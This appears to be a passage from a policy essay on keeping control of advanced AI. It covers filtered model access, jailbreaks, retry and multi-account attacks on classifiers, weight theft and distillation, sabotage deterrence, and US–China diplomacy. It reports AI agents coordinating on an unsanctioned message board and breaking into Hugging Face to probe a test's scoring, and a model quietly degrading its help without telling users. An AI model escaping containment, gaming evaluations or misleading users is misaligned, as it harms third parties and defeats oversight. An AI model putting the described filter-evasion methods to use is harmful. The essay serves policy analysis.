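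Inspectors could compare the number of chips factories ship with the number owners register or destroy. A growing gap would suggest a hidden stockpile. So would a falling black-market price for chips, unless demand had fallen too. Another warning sign would be experienced AI researchers leaving their jobs with no record of where they went.

The United States and China could also compare the secret sites each had found independently, to estimate how many both had missed. Suppose each had found 20. If 16 of those were the same, there would probably be about 25 sites in total, and the two countries would have missed only one. If only four were the same, the total would be nearer 100, with about 64 still hidden. The true number could be higher in either case, because both countries would tend to miss the best-hidden sites.

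A council member might also refuse an inspection of one of its data centres. It could have an innocent reason, such as protecting military secrets, but the other member could not be sure and would have to consider restarting its own programme.

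## Limiting who may use unfiltered systems

A ban on building would leave open who may use the powerful systems that incumbents already run. One proposal is to give the public filtered access and very few people unfiltered access. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* describes an arrangement in which the public can use AI only through a central authority, which restricts some uses in robotics, AI research, biology, engineering and materials science. If that worked, it would help keep the order stable, because newcomers would gain more by complying and would get no better at challenging the incumbents.

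Herd thinks it would be difficult to give the public access to AI that can counterbalance the leading systems but can't take over or create superweapons. In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, he compares distributed AI to "a gun that can turn into a nuke". Filtering is meant to avoid this problem by blocking dangerous uses of a strong model, so that the public doesn't have to use a weak one.

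### How filtered access works

Developers first train a model to refuse dangerous requests. Users sometimes get past these refusals with unusual prompts, a practice called jailbreaking, so developers add classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and can stop the main model from responding. Providers also search stored conversations for attacks spread over many requests. Identity checks let them give some users looser settings than others.

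Classifiers sometimes block harmless requests and allow dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who gets slightly past the classifier reaches only this "safety margin" and not the dangerous material beyond it. A wider margin gives more protection but frustrates more ordinary users.

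Because attackers are rare, almost everyone the classifier stops will be harmless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten million people use a system in a day and ten of them want help with a weapon. A classifier that catches 99 per cent of attackers and wrongly stops 5 per cent of everyone else will stop about 500,000 harmless people along with the ten attackers. No provider could investigate them all. Knowing that a user works at a vaccine laboratory, for example, would make it much easier to tell harmless users from attackers.

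Attackers can also try more than once. If each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of getting through, a hundred attempts have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Closing the account after ten attempts cuts this to about 10 per cent, but an attacker with ten accounts can still make a hundred attempts and has the same 63 per cent chance. How well a filter works therefore depends heavily on how hard it is to open another account.

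### One model under two sets of safeguards

In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills. On 9 June, Anthropic released a successor as Claude Fable 5 for general use and as Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted, for the Glasswing partners. When Fable's classifiers detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the system told the user. This happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. In the rest, Anthropic said, Fable performed effectively as well as Mythos.

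Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September, describes a finer set of tiers.

| User | Available system | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| General public | Fable 5.1 | Can find software flaws but not write code to exploit them; weaker models handle research biology |
| Vetted security professionals | Some weaker models with looser cyber safeguards, with Mythos models to follow | Defensive work only |
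| Vetted life scientists | Mythos 5.1 with safeguards suited to professional research | All other safeguards stay on |

At first, only some American organisations could use Mythos 5.1, though Anthropic was working with the US government to add others at home and abroad.

OpenAI took a similar approach to GPT-6 Astra that month. It rated Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI planned to widen access and offer less restrictive cyber safeguards through a programme called Daybreak. Both companies still had restricted tiers in November.

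Early access gives defenders time to adapt, and developers can extend that time by keeping the filter in place. Glasswing partners had Mythos Preview for about two months before Fable's release, and for about five months before the public could use Fable 5.1 to look for software flaws.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Three days after Fable 5 launched, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get permission before letting any foreign national use it or Mythos 5. The order came in a private letter, according to Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived on 12 June and covered even the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

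The letter gave no specific details of the government's concern. Anthropic later said that officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable's safeguards. The researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. Most of the public evidence about the government's reasons comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in showing that the problem was minor.

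Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also stops harmless coding requests more often. It also says that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The government let some American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June, and Fable came back the next day. Ghaffary and Eastland report that, according to a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, the company also agreed to cooperate with officials on protocols and standards covering later models.

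The suspension is good evidence that a government can shut down a model within hours if it runs on a company's servers. It is much weaker evidence that a government can restrict only the people it means to, because an order aimed at foreigners also cut off Americans, including those who were using Mythos to defend software.

Anthropic and the government also disagreed about how serious a bypass has to be to justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity score with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The score would depend on how much more a bypass lets the user do than existing tools do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon technique would score low on the first of these.

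That first criterion seems the most important for a closed order, because a filter can withhold only what people can't get elsewhere. The same filter on the same model protects less as unfiltered alternatives improve.

### How much effort the safeguards have withstood

Before Fable's launch, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for weaknesses. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, they found no universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. Another outside tester asked Fable directly for help with cyberattacks, sometimes using one of 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and Fable never complied. But the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial test. In September, Anthropic said it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards.

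Ten people working full time could put in 1,000 hours in two and a half weeks, and a hostile state could put in far more. But real attackers also have to keep providers from noticing them and closing their accounts, so the hours aren't directly comparable. The institute's result is probably more worrying, because a skilled government team is the closest available stand-in for a hostile state.

Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to bypasses. It aims to make the remaining ones slow and difficult enough that it can catch attackers before they use them at scale. This is a reasonable aim for cybercrime, where attackers often need continuing help. It is less reassuring for pathogens, because someone who gets the right answers once may not need more help.

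### Ways around the filter

A thief who stole a model's weights (its trained parameters) could avoid most of the safeguards, because the classifiers, account checks and stored conversations are separate from the model. The trained refusals would remain, but Esvelt's experiment with an open model suggests that removing them is cheap. The thief would still need enough chips to run the model, but nobody could switch off the stolen copy remotely, the way Anthropic switched off Fable in June.

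Restricting access to a closed model is useful only while downloadable models lag behind it in dangerous capabilities. Developers in other countries also don't have to use the same filters. Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was one of the models that could find the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report.

A rival can also copy a model's abilities through ordinary access by distillation, which means training a new model on the stronger model's outputs. Anthropic says that people often do this on an industrial scale with thousands of fake accounts, and that Fable 5.1 blocks one publicly documented technique, initially only for new accounts. A filter gives partial protection, since a model trained on filtered answers would see few direct examples of weapons work. That model could still learn general reasoning and programming, and its owner could add the missing knowledge from other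 sources. Distillation may be the hardest leak to stop without making public access less useful, because any useful answer can also serve as training data.

Trusted users may also leak their unfiltered access, perhaps through a bribed employee or a stolen password, and the risk grows with the number of users. If each organisation has an independent 1 per cent chance of a leak each year, the chance of at least one leak in a given year is 39 per cent with 50 organisations and over 99 per cent with 500. VKTR refers to reports that an unauthorised group got into what it calls Anthropic's most dangerous AI within days of its launch. A leaked login is less serious than leaked weights, because the developer can cancel it.

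Providers can catch some of this misuse if they keep records, but business customers often don't want them to. In June, Anthropic required 30-day storage of all conversations with its Mythos-class models. By September, after complaints, Anthropic was letting eligible customers use Fable 5.1 with no storage until a replacement system was ready. Under that system, customers will store the records themselves and, by default, do any human review. Anthropic says it will still be able to detect misuse, but an organisation that is misusing the model can't be relied on to review its own records.

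### When the holder loses control

Access rules are of little use if the system's holder can't contain it. In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models. METR investigated the following month and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test's scoring worked. It ended on 13 July, but OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

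Keeping newcomers out would not have prevented this, because the agents already belonged to an incumbent. Fewer laboratories would probably have fewer such accidents, but the remaining ones would still need strict outside inspection. Incumbents also run their most capable models internally before anyone else can use them, often with fewer filters, so a closed order would concentrate this danger among its own members.

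### Who decides what to filter

For a closed order, the most important filter may be the one on AI research. At launch, Fable 5 also limited help with developing frontier language models, including training infrastructure and chip design. Fortune (2026) reported that the model still answered these requests, but that Anthropic made its help less effective without telling the user. The company expected this to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes the company's explanation that recent models can accelerate their own development.

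After an outcry, Anthropic apologised, made the restriction visible and had Opus 4.8 answer the affected requests. Willison welcomed the change but wanted the company to drop this category of restrictions entirely. Nathan Lambert was less opposed to filtering in general. In *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, he argues that Anthropic was entitled to impose its visible cyber and biology filters, and that the hidden filter caused the harm.

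Users who are told about a filter can object to it, but disclosure doesn't settle whether a company should decide who may use its product for AI research. METR's findings about the acceleration at Anthropic make the stated worry quite reasonable. But the restriction also holds back its competitors while Anthropic uses its own models for the same kind of work. An independent body with access to the blocked requests could judge whether the rule serves safety or protects the company's lead better than outsiders who can't see them.

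The US government has also begun to decide who gets access, partly through private letters and informal requests. At its request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 Sol only to partners the administration had approved. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a fair and transparent process set out in law. The company complains in Engadget's *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the June order did not follow such a process.

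Anthropic has since promised officials earlier access to its models and safeguards, which should reduce the chance of another sudden shutdown. This arrangement would also leave one company and one government with most of the control over what people elsewhere can use. A British minister said the suspension had also affected customers in Britain and raised the question of technological sovereignty, according to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*.

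### Whether ordinary science can get through

Biology is hard to filter because harmful and beneficial work can look the same. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists make by growing the pathogen they want to protect people from. The scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A drug company and a poisoner might ask an AI the same question about that venom.

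Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked. In August, it rewrote the rules for the classifier that screens requests, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, these changes reduced the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85 per cent. Fable could then help people interpret laboratory results and give doctors more support with clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, so professional biologists and drug developers couldn't use Fable for their main work. The announcement doesn't include the number of dangerous requests the new classifier misses, so outsiders can't tell how much of the reduction came from more accurate classification and how much from a looser standard.

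Researchers may lose a lot by being shut out. Anthropic asked Mythos 5.1 to design proteins that would attach to 12 targets, an early step in making many drugs, and sent the designs to two outside organisations for testing. Nearly half of the designs worked, compared with the 10 to 15 per cent that Anthropic says is typical.

The filters of late 2026 could therefore let through everyday medical questions but not much professional biology. Anthropic responded by checking who was asking as well as what they asked. In late August, it said it had enrolled the first participants in an access programme for life scientists, while other biology and chemistry researchers had to keep using weaker models. Identity checks probably suit a large drug company better than a small laboratory in a country that Washington distrusts. They also do little to stop a vetted scientist with bad intentions. If a closed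 order relied on such checks, its members would decide who in the world may do advanced biology.

### Signs that the tiers are holding or eroding

The most useful sign of how much restricting access helps defenders would be the gap between what vetted users can do with an unfiltered model and what anyone can do with the best downloadable one. Testers could measure this gap by giving both models the same secret set of hacking and biology tasks every few months. If the downloadable model caught up within six months, the restriction would have given defenders at most six extra months to prepare.

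Government institutes could report how many hours an expert team needs to find a universal jailbreak in each new model. If that time rose for similarly skilled teams, safeguards would probably be improving faster than the techniques for beating them. When developers announce that their classifiers block fewer harmless requests, they could also publish how many dangerous requests the classifiers miss.

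Inspectors could test the vetting by applying for trusted access with false credentials and counting how often they succeed. They could also watch for people selling unfiltered accounts. More sellers and lower prices would suggest that unapproved users were getting access more easily, unless buyers had found something better. Copying a restricted model is harder to detect, but a newcomer's model would be suspicious if it made the same unusual mistakes, especially if the newcomer had little compute.

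Inspectors could test containment by planting a harmless agent that tries to contact outside systems and timing how long the developer takes to notice. A week, which is how long OpenAI took in July, would be a poor result. Large and repeated reductions in that time would be a good sign, but a system able to copy itself elsewhere might need only minutes to do so.

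## Whether rival and excluded states would accept the limits

When the US government suspended Fable 5 in June, British customers lost access too, and their government could do little except complain. A rival with its own laboratories and nuclear weapons would have more options. Incumbents could try to force such a state to accept limits, deter it with threats of sabotage, or negotiate.

### Shutting down every rival at once

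A pivotal act is a single decisive action, taken with advanced AI, that stops everyone else from building dangerous AI. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes several forms it could take. A laboratory's AI could hack into competitors' computers and destroy their data, or send out tiny robots to wreck chips without directly hurting anyone. It could also run mass media campaigns to get rival companies legally shut down, or threaten them. Supporters of such an act argue that if the first group to build safe AI lets other projects continue, one of them will eventually build an unsafe AI that causes human extinction.

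Critch agrees that the danger is real but disagrees with the conclusion. He expects a company building such an AI to develop other surprising capabilities first. The company could show these to influential outsiders, giving them a reason to support regulation, so it wouldn't have to do everything itself by force.

Critch also thinks the plan does harm long before anyone carries it out. A team that sees the rest of the world as an adversary will struggle to work with other institutions and, as it grows, will start to distrust its own members. Competitors will hear about the plan when employees change jobs, and will race harder and take more risks out of fear. The AI that plans the attack might also be deceptive. Critch wants humanity to have ways of disabling AI hardware in an emergency, but he doesn't want AI developers to be the ones planning to build them.

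A commenter on Critch's essay replies that supporters of pivotal acts are just much more pessimistic about persuading governments, and aren't making a logical mistake. The events of 2026 give each side some support. The suspension of Fable 5 showed that officials can react quickly when a capability worries them. But at the November summit in Shenzhen, President Trump said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

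A pivotal act is a kind of first strike, so it is hard to argue both that a first strike would win and that a pivotal act is infeasible. If Herd is right that the first holder to attack would probably win, the leading incumbent could presumably attack first and shut everyone else down. If no one could disable all their rivals, striking first is less decisive than Herd thinks, and a world with many holders is safer.

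The two claims can both be true only if a pivotal act is harder than an ordinary first strike, which may well be the case. A ruthless attacker could win by killing most of its enemies, whereas a pivotal act is supposed to spare people and keep the projects closed afterwards. It also has to disable every project. If an AI had an independent 95 per cent chance of disabling each one, it would disable all of them about 60 per cent of the time if there were ten, and 36 per cent if there were twenty. A nuclear state that survived a failed attempt might treat it as the start of a war. If pivotal acts are this much harder, only people willing to accept mass death could benefit from striking first, which is probably worse than a world where anyone could.

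### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, expect states to stop one another from seeking a monopoly. They argue that a state racing to build superintelligence endangers its rivals whether it succeeds or loses control of it, so its rivals will sabotage the project. A state that expects this has little reason to start. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the AI superpowers.

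Sabotage could escalate in steps. A state would begin by spying on a rival's developers, and might then bribe or blackmail an insider to corrupt training data, or have hackers make chips fail more often. If that didn't work, it could openly attack a data centre's cooling systems or power supply, and then bomb the data centre itself, although Hendrycks and colleagues think bombing would probably be unnecessary. As a last resort, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI.

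They also argue that a state couldn't protect its project by burying it. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build and could cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. They want states to agree not to fortify data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. They also want states to make clear which actions would provoke which responses, and to put large data centres far from cities.

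Under MAIM, the great powers would restrain one another with threats, but the scheme still depends on denying newcomers the technology. Hendrycks and colleagues say that deterrence works only if dangerous capabilities stay with rational actors, so they add a non-proliferation programme aimed mainly at terrorists and rogue regimes. Governments would track AI chips and stop smuggling, protect model weights from theft, and push companies to block malicious use.

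It is unclear how the superpowers would treat a middle-sized state with an ambitious AI programme. The controls that keep chips from terrorists would work equally well against a government that the superpowers merely disliked.

### Whether a rival would strike in time

RAND researchers have criticised MAIM, the deterrence proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy*. One of them argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat isn't credible because neither the United States nor China could carry it out without nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* relies more on cyberattacks. Training runs are unpredictable even when nobody interferes, so a saboteur can pass off an attack as an ordinary fault. This makes sabotage easier but weakens it as a deterrent, because a government that blames its own engineers for the failure has no reason to think a rival will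 stop the next attempt.

Timing is also difficult, because by the time a state has enough evidence to justify sabotaging a rival's project, sabotage may no longer work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the state would lose 100 if the project succeeded and 40 from retaliation if it sabotaged the project. If early sabotage works 90 per cent of the time, it is worthwhile once the state thinks the project has more than a 44 per cent chance of succeeding. If the state waits for better evidence and sabotage then works only half the time, it has to put that chance above 80 per cent.

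Early detection looks harder still because even METR, with access to Anthropic's internal research, could offer only a best guess about what had caused the company's speed-up. A foreign intelligence agency would have to make a similar judgement from outside, then decide when gradual acceleration had become a bid for dominance. In Perry World House's collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that most of the danger comes from the long period of ambiguity before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, because ambiguity makes miscalculation more likely.

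*Superintelligence Strategy* offers a partial answer to these doubts. The threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections rather than rely on spying alone. AI inspectors could examine a developer's code on site and report only whether it was building a dangerous new model, without revealing any secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues call this speculative but increasingly plausible. Their argument also requires sabotage only to be likely enough to deter a government. Under the earlier detection formula, though, the chance of getting caught in time has to be very high when success would bring control of the future.

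The claim that MAIM is already in force also looks weak in late 2026. American companies have openly described how their models speed up AI research. China's visible response has been to open talks and build its own chips. Covert sabotage might leave no public trace, and Beijing may not think anyone is close enough to superintelligence to justify an attack. But if American companies have been accelerating without fear of sabotage, the threat isn't deterring them yet.

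Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the standoff to last for decades, but see it as a way to postpone superintelligence while states develop better verification. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) is less ambitious. It advises the United States to prepare to withstand whatever happens by building a more resilient AI ecosystem and ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. This strategy doesn't depend on rivals accepting any limits and doesn't aim to slow anyone down.

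### What kind of game the race is

Whether states would agree to limits depends partly on whether each would still prefer to race if it knew the others would hold back. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* illustrates this with a simple model of a nuclear arms race. Building weapons costs 1, and a state that has them when its opponent doesn't can take 2 from it. If only one state builds, it ends up with 1 and its opponent with −2. If both build, each ends up with −1. Each state does better by building whatever the other does, so both build and end up worse off than if neither had.

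Root's RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), starts from the same kind of game, with the United States and China as the only players. Their economies grow most if they cooperate, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other. Sabotage is the bad outcome in Root's first model, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues hope the threat of it will keep the peace.

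Root then adds repeated play, the option of a pre-emptive strike and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce. Each addition makes the competition worse. This is surprising for repeated play, which usually makes cooperation easier. The arms race above suggests one possible reason. If each state would respond to a single betrayal by building weapons forever, cooperation can survive when the chance of another round is at least 50 per cent. That minimum rises to 91 per cent if a wonder weapon increases the lone builder's gain from 1 to 10. A weapon that could end the contest also makes another round less likely.

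Root's final model includes dangers that grow over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse, proliferation and AI that doesn't follow its makers' intentions. These could create conditions for cooperation on non-proliferation. So the model gives some support to a closed order run by two powers, but only if both take the shared dangers seriously. It offers little evidence on whether other states would accept that order, because they aren't players in it.

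Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman are more hopeful in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). The usual reason for racing to build superintelligence is that it would give its owner a decisive military advantage. But if it is that powerful, they argue, a race could also provoke a war between great powers, end in loss of control, or undermine liberal democracy in the country that wins. Anyone who thinks superintelligence is worth racing for should therefore also think the race is very dangerous. They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer to hold back if it could be confident that the other would too.

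Shared danger can turn the arms race into a trust dilemma. Suppose the risk of catastrophe gives each side an expected loss of 1.5 if one country races and 2 if both do.

| A state's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back, no shared danger | 0 | −2 |
| Race, no shared danger | 1 | −1 |
| Hold back, with shared danger | 0 | −3.5 |
| Race, with shared danger | −0.5 | −3 |

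*Payoffs to one state, with invented numbers.*

In the original arms race, a state would not do better by holding back, however confident it was that its rival would do the same. With the shared danger, it does better by holding back if it thinks there is at least a 50 per cent chance that its rival will too. Inspections of data centres could provide that confidence.

If the danger were only a third as large, racing alone would be worth 0.5 and the game would again be a prisoner's dilemma. Leaders will act on how large they believe the danger to be, and they may disagree with the experts. Trump said in Shenzhen that superintelligence is "almost completely good", though he added that it needs watching. A leader who believes that probably still faces a prisoner's dilemma, even if Katzke and Futerman are right about the risks.

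### Bargaining while power is shifting

Even rivals who distrust each other could in principle agree to split the gains. Suppose superintelligence is a prize worth 100. One state has a 20 per cent chance of winning it, its rival has the other 80 per cent, and each would lose 15 by competing, whether or not it wins. The weaker state then expects 20 − 15 = 5 from competing, and the stronger expects 80 − 15 = 65. Both would be better off with any credible split that gives the weaker state between 5 and 35.

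In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when bargains like this are available. One of his answers is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has reasons to bluff. If Washington thought it had a 90 per cent chance of winning and Beijing thought its own chance was 40 per cent, they would demand at least 75 and 25 per cent of the prize, which is all of it. If either side became more optimistic, no split would satisfy both.

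Another of his answers is that a state may be unable to commit to keeping a bargain once it becomes stronger. A state that has won the race and made itself secure has no material reason to keep sharing with the loser. Suppose the weaker state currently has a 50 per cent chance of stopping the leader by force, and would again lose 15 by fighting. It expects 50 − 15 = 35 from acting now. If promises become worthless after the leader wins, the weaker state needs the full 35 beforehand, but the leader may not have that much to give because most of what superintelligence could produce doesn't exist yet. The weaker state might then attack even though both sides would prefer a fair split.

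A state that lost the AI race could hold the winner to its promises if it could still punish a breach. Fearon argues in the Perry World House collection that AGI won't overturn mutual nuclear vulnerability. If he is right, a losing state with nuclear weapons could still punish the winner. Hendrycks and colleagues are less sure, because AI might find submarines and mobile missile launchers or make missile defence work. States without nuclear weapons would have less to bargain with in either case. Fearon also warns that AGI could spread weapons of mass destruction, which would give weaker states more bargaining power but make the world more dangerous.

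In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that states need to make deals to share power before they know who will win. Once a state has won, it no longer has a reason to insure itself against losing. Suppose two states compete for a prize of size 100, and each values its share at the square root of the share's size. The whole prize is then worth 10 to a state, and half of it about 7. With even odds of winning everything or nothing, the race is worth 5 to each state, the same as a guaranteed share of 25. Guaranteeing both states 25 leaves 50 to bargain over, even ignoring any losses from racing.

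| Leader's chance of winning | Leader needs at least | Follower needs at least | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| 80% | 64 | 4 | 32 |
| 99% | 98 | 0.01 | 2 |

A deal remains possible until the end, but the leader gains less and less from it. After the September summit, Trump told reporters that China wanted to halt American progress because the United States was far ahead, according to the Emirati newspaper *Al Bayan*. He said the United States would keep its lead, which suggests he thinks it is much more likely than not to win. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, agrees that the United States is ahead but thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Both governments may therefore prefer to wait, the United States because it expects to win and China because it hopes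 to bargain later from a stronger position.

### Giving several states an off-switch

States could reduce their reliance on promises by sharing the means of enforcement. Under a multi-sovereign plan, several governments would each keep some ability to stop a dangerous project, so none would have to trust a single enforcer. Hendrycks and colleagues briefly suggest a joint off-switch as one way to make MAIM more stable. A state that lost the race but held a key to the switch could shut down the winner's systems if the winner broke the deal, as long as the winner couldn't build new systems that lacked the switch.

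The rule for using the switch matters a great deal. Suppose each of five states has an independent 40 per cent chance of detecting a dangerous project in time, and a 2 per cent chance each year of wrongly judging a harmless one dangerous.

| States that must agree to a shutdown | Stops a dangerous project | Wrongly stops a harmless one in a year |
|---|---|---|
| One | 92% | 10% |
| Two | 66% | 0.4% |
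| All five | 1% | Almost never |

Requiring two states to agree prevents nearly all the mistakes but lets about a third of the dangerous projects through. Requiring all five to agree makes the switch almost useless. The MIRI draft treaty has the same problem, because one member of its executive council can block an inspection. Allies that share intelligence would tend to make the same mistakes, so requiring a second state to agree would prevent fewer mistakes in practice.

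A newcomer would have a good reason to join if it received a key, because it could then protect itself against the incumbents. But each key-holder could use the switch for blackmail. If two votes are enough, two allied states could threaten to shut down everyone's AI unless the others gave them a larger share. Incumbents would probably offer keys only to states strong enough to cause serious trouble without one. That might keep the order stable, but it would do little for the weaker states that most need protection.

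### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House said they also agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency, used "artificial intelligence" instead. China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

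On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also warned that their interests would not always coincide, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres.

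Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said afterwards they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action. VOA found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance or what counts as a major action. The two presidents planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December, with their disputes over chips and export controls still unresolved.

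The incident channel may be the most useful of these agreements. If OpenAI's agents had attacked a Chinese power grid in July instead of Hugging Face, Beijing might have spent a week wondering whether Washington was responsible. A quick, honest warning could prevent retaliation. But Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy interviewed by VOA, points out that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree which incidents were serious enough to pass on.

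None of this limits what either country may build. Bessent wants American laboratories to keep their lead, which he calls the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. McGuire thinks the September results may already be close to the most the current relationship allows. The talks make accidental war somewhat less likely and could build trust for a later treaty, but the two governments have not begun to form a joint order that could keep others out.

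### The nuclear record and the states left out

Nuclear weapons provide the best evidence that most states will accept an order that favours a few. In 1963, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, recognised only five nuclear powers. Almost every other state agreed not to build nuclear weapons in return for help with civilian nuclear energy and a promise that the five would work towards disarmament. South Africa even dismantled weapons it had already made.

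But the nuclear order was never fully closed. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed outside the treaty and built weapons, and North Korea joined it and later left. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously discussed crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It didn't do so, and China tested a bomb in 1964. The treaty later recognised China as one of the five nuclear-weapon states.

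The bargain would be much harder to repeat with AI. A country can have a modern economy without nuclear weapons, but giving up frontier AI might leave it behind in medicine, industry and defence all at once. Filtered access could make up for some of that, as civilian reactors did under the treaty. But a provider can switch off an AI model within hours, whereas a reactor can keep running at least until its fuel runs out, even if the supplier changes its mind. AI training also keeps getting cheaper, while uranium enrichment has stayed difficult for eighty years.

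Many states without nuclear weapons also have a nuclear ally that promises to defend them. Such promises would need to cover AI attacks, and weaker guarantees have failed before. In 1994, Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in return for assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain that they would respect its borders. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Governments that remember this will probably want more than a written assurance before they give up superintelligence.

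Incumbents may be unable to ignore small states, because states too weak to compete alone could still gain by joining forces. Suppose a prize is worth 100 and competing for it costs 15. A country with a 4 per cent chance of winning would expect to lose 11, so it would have no reason to compete. If five such countries pooled their efforts and split a single cost of 15, they would have a 20 per cent chance of winning and an expected gain of 5 between them. Incumbents would then have to offer them something or keep them from working together.

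A few of the states left out of the US–China talks also have leverage now. The Netherlands and Taiwan could each disrupt a settlement without their own superintelligence by slowing the supply of chips to the incumbents. Threatening this would be dangerous for Taiwan, which depends on American protection against China. The Netherlands has more freedom to make such a threat, especially if it acts with the rest of the European Union.

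Other countries already bear some of the risks without having a say. Australia reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA, but the planned incident channel covers only Washington and Beijing. The incumbents would give up very little by extending it to other governments, but much more by guaranteeing them a share of the benefits or giving them a key to an off-switch. They will have less reason to offer either once they no longer need anyone else's chips.

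## Challenges from elites, companies and the public

A closed order could satisfy every rival state and still be brought down from within. Officials or engineers might seize the systems that enforce it, companies might ignore limits that cost them money, and the public might turn against an order it did not choose.

### How rulers lose power

Dictatorships provide the closest historical evidence on insiders, because a few people hold power and no independent court can settle their disputes. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Milan Svolik studied authoritarian leaders who lost office by nonconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, which excludes natural deaths, elections, hereditary successions and votes by ruling bodies. He could establish how 303 of these leaders lost office.

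| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

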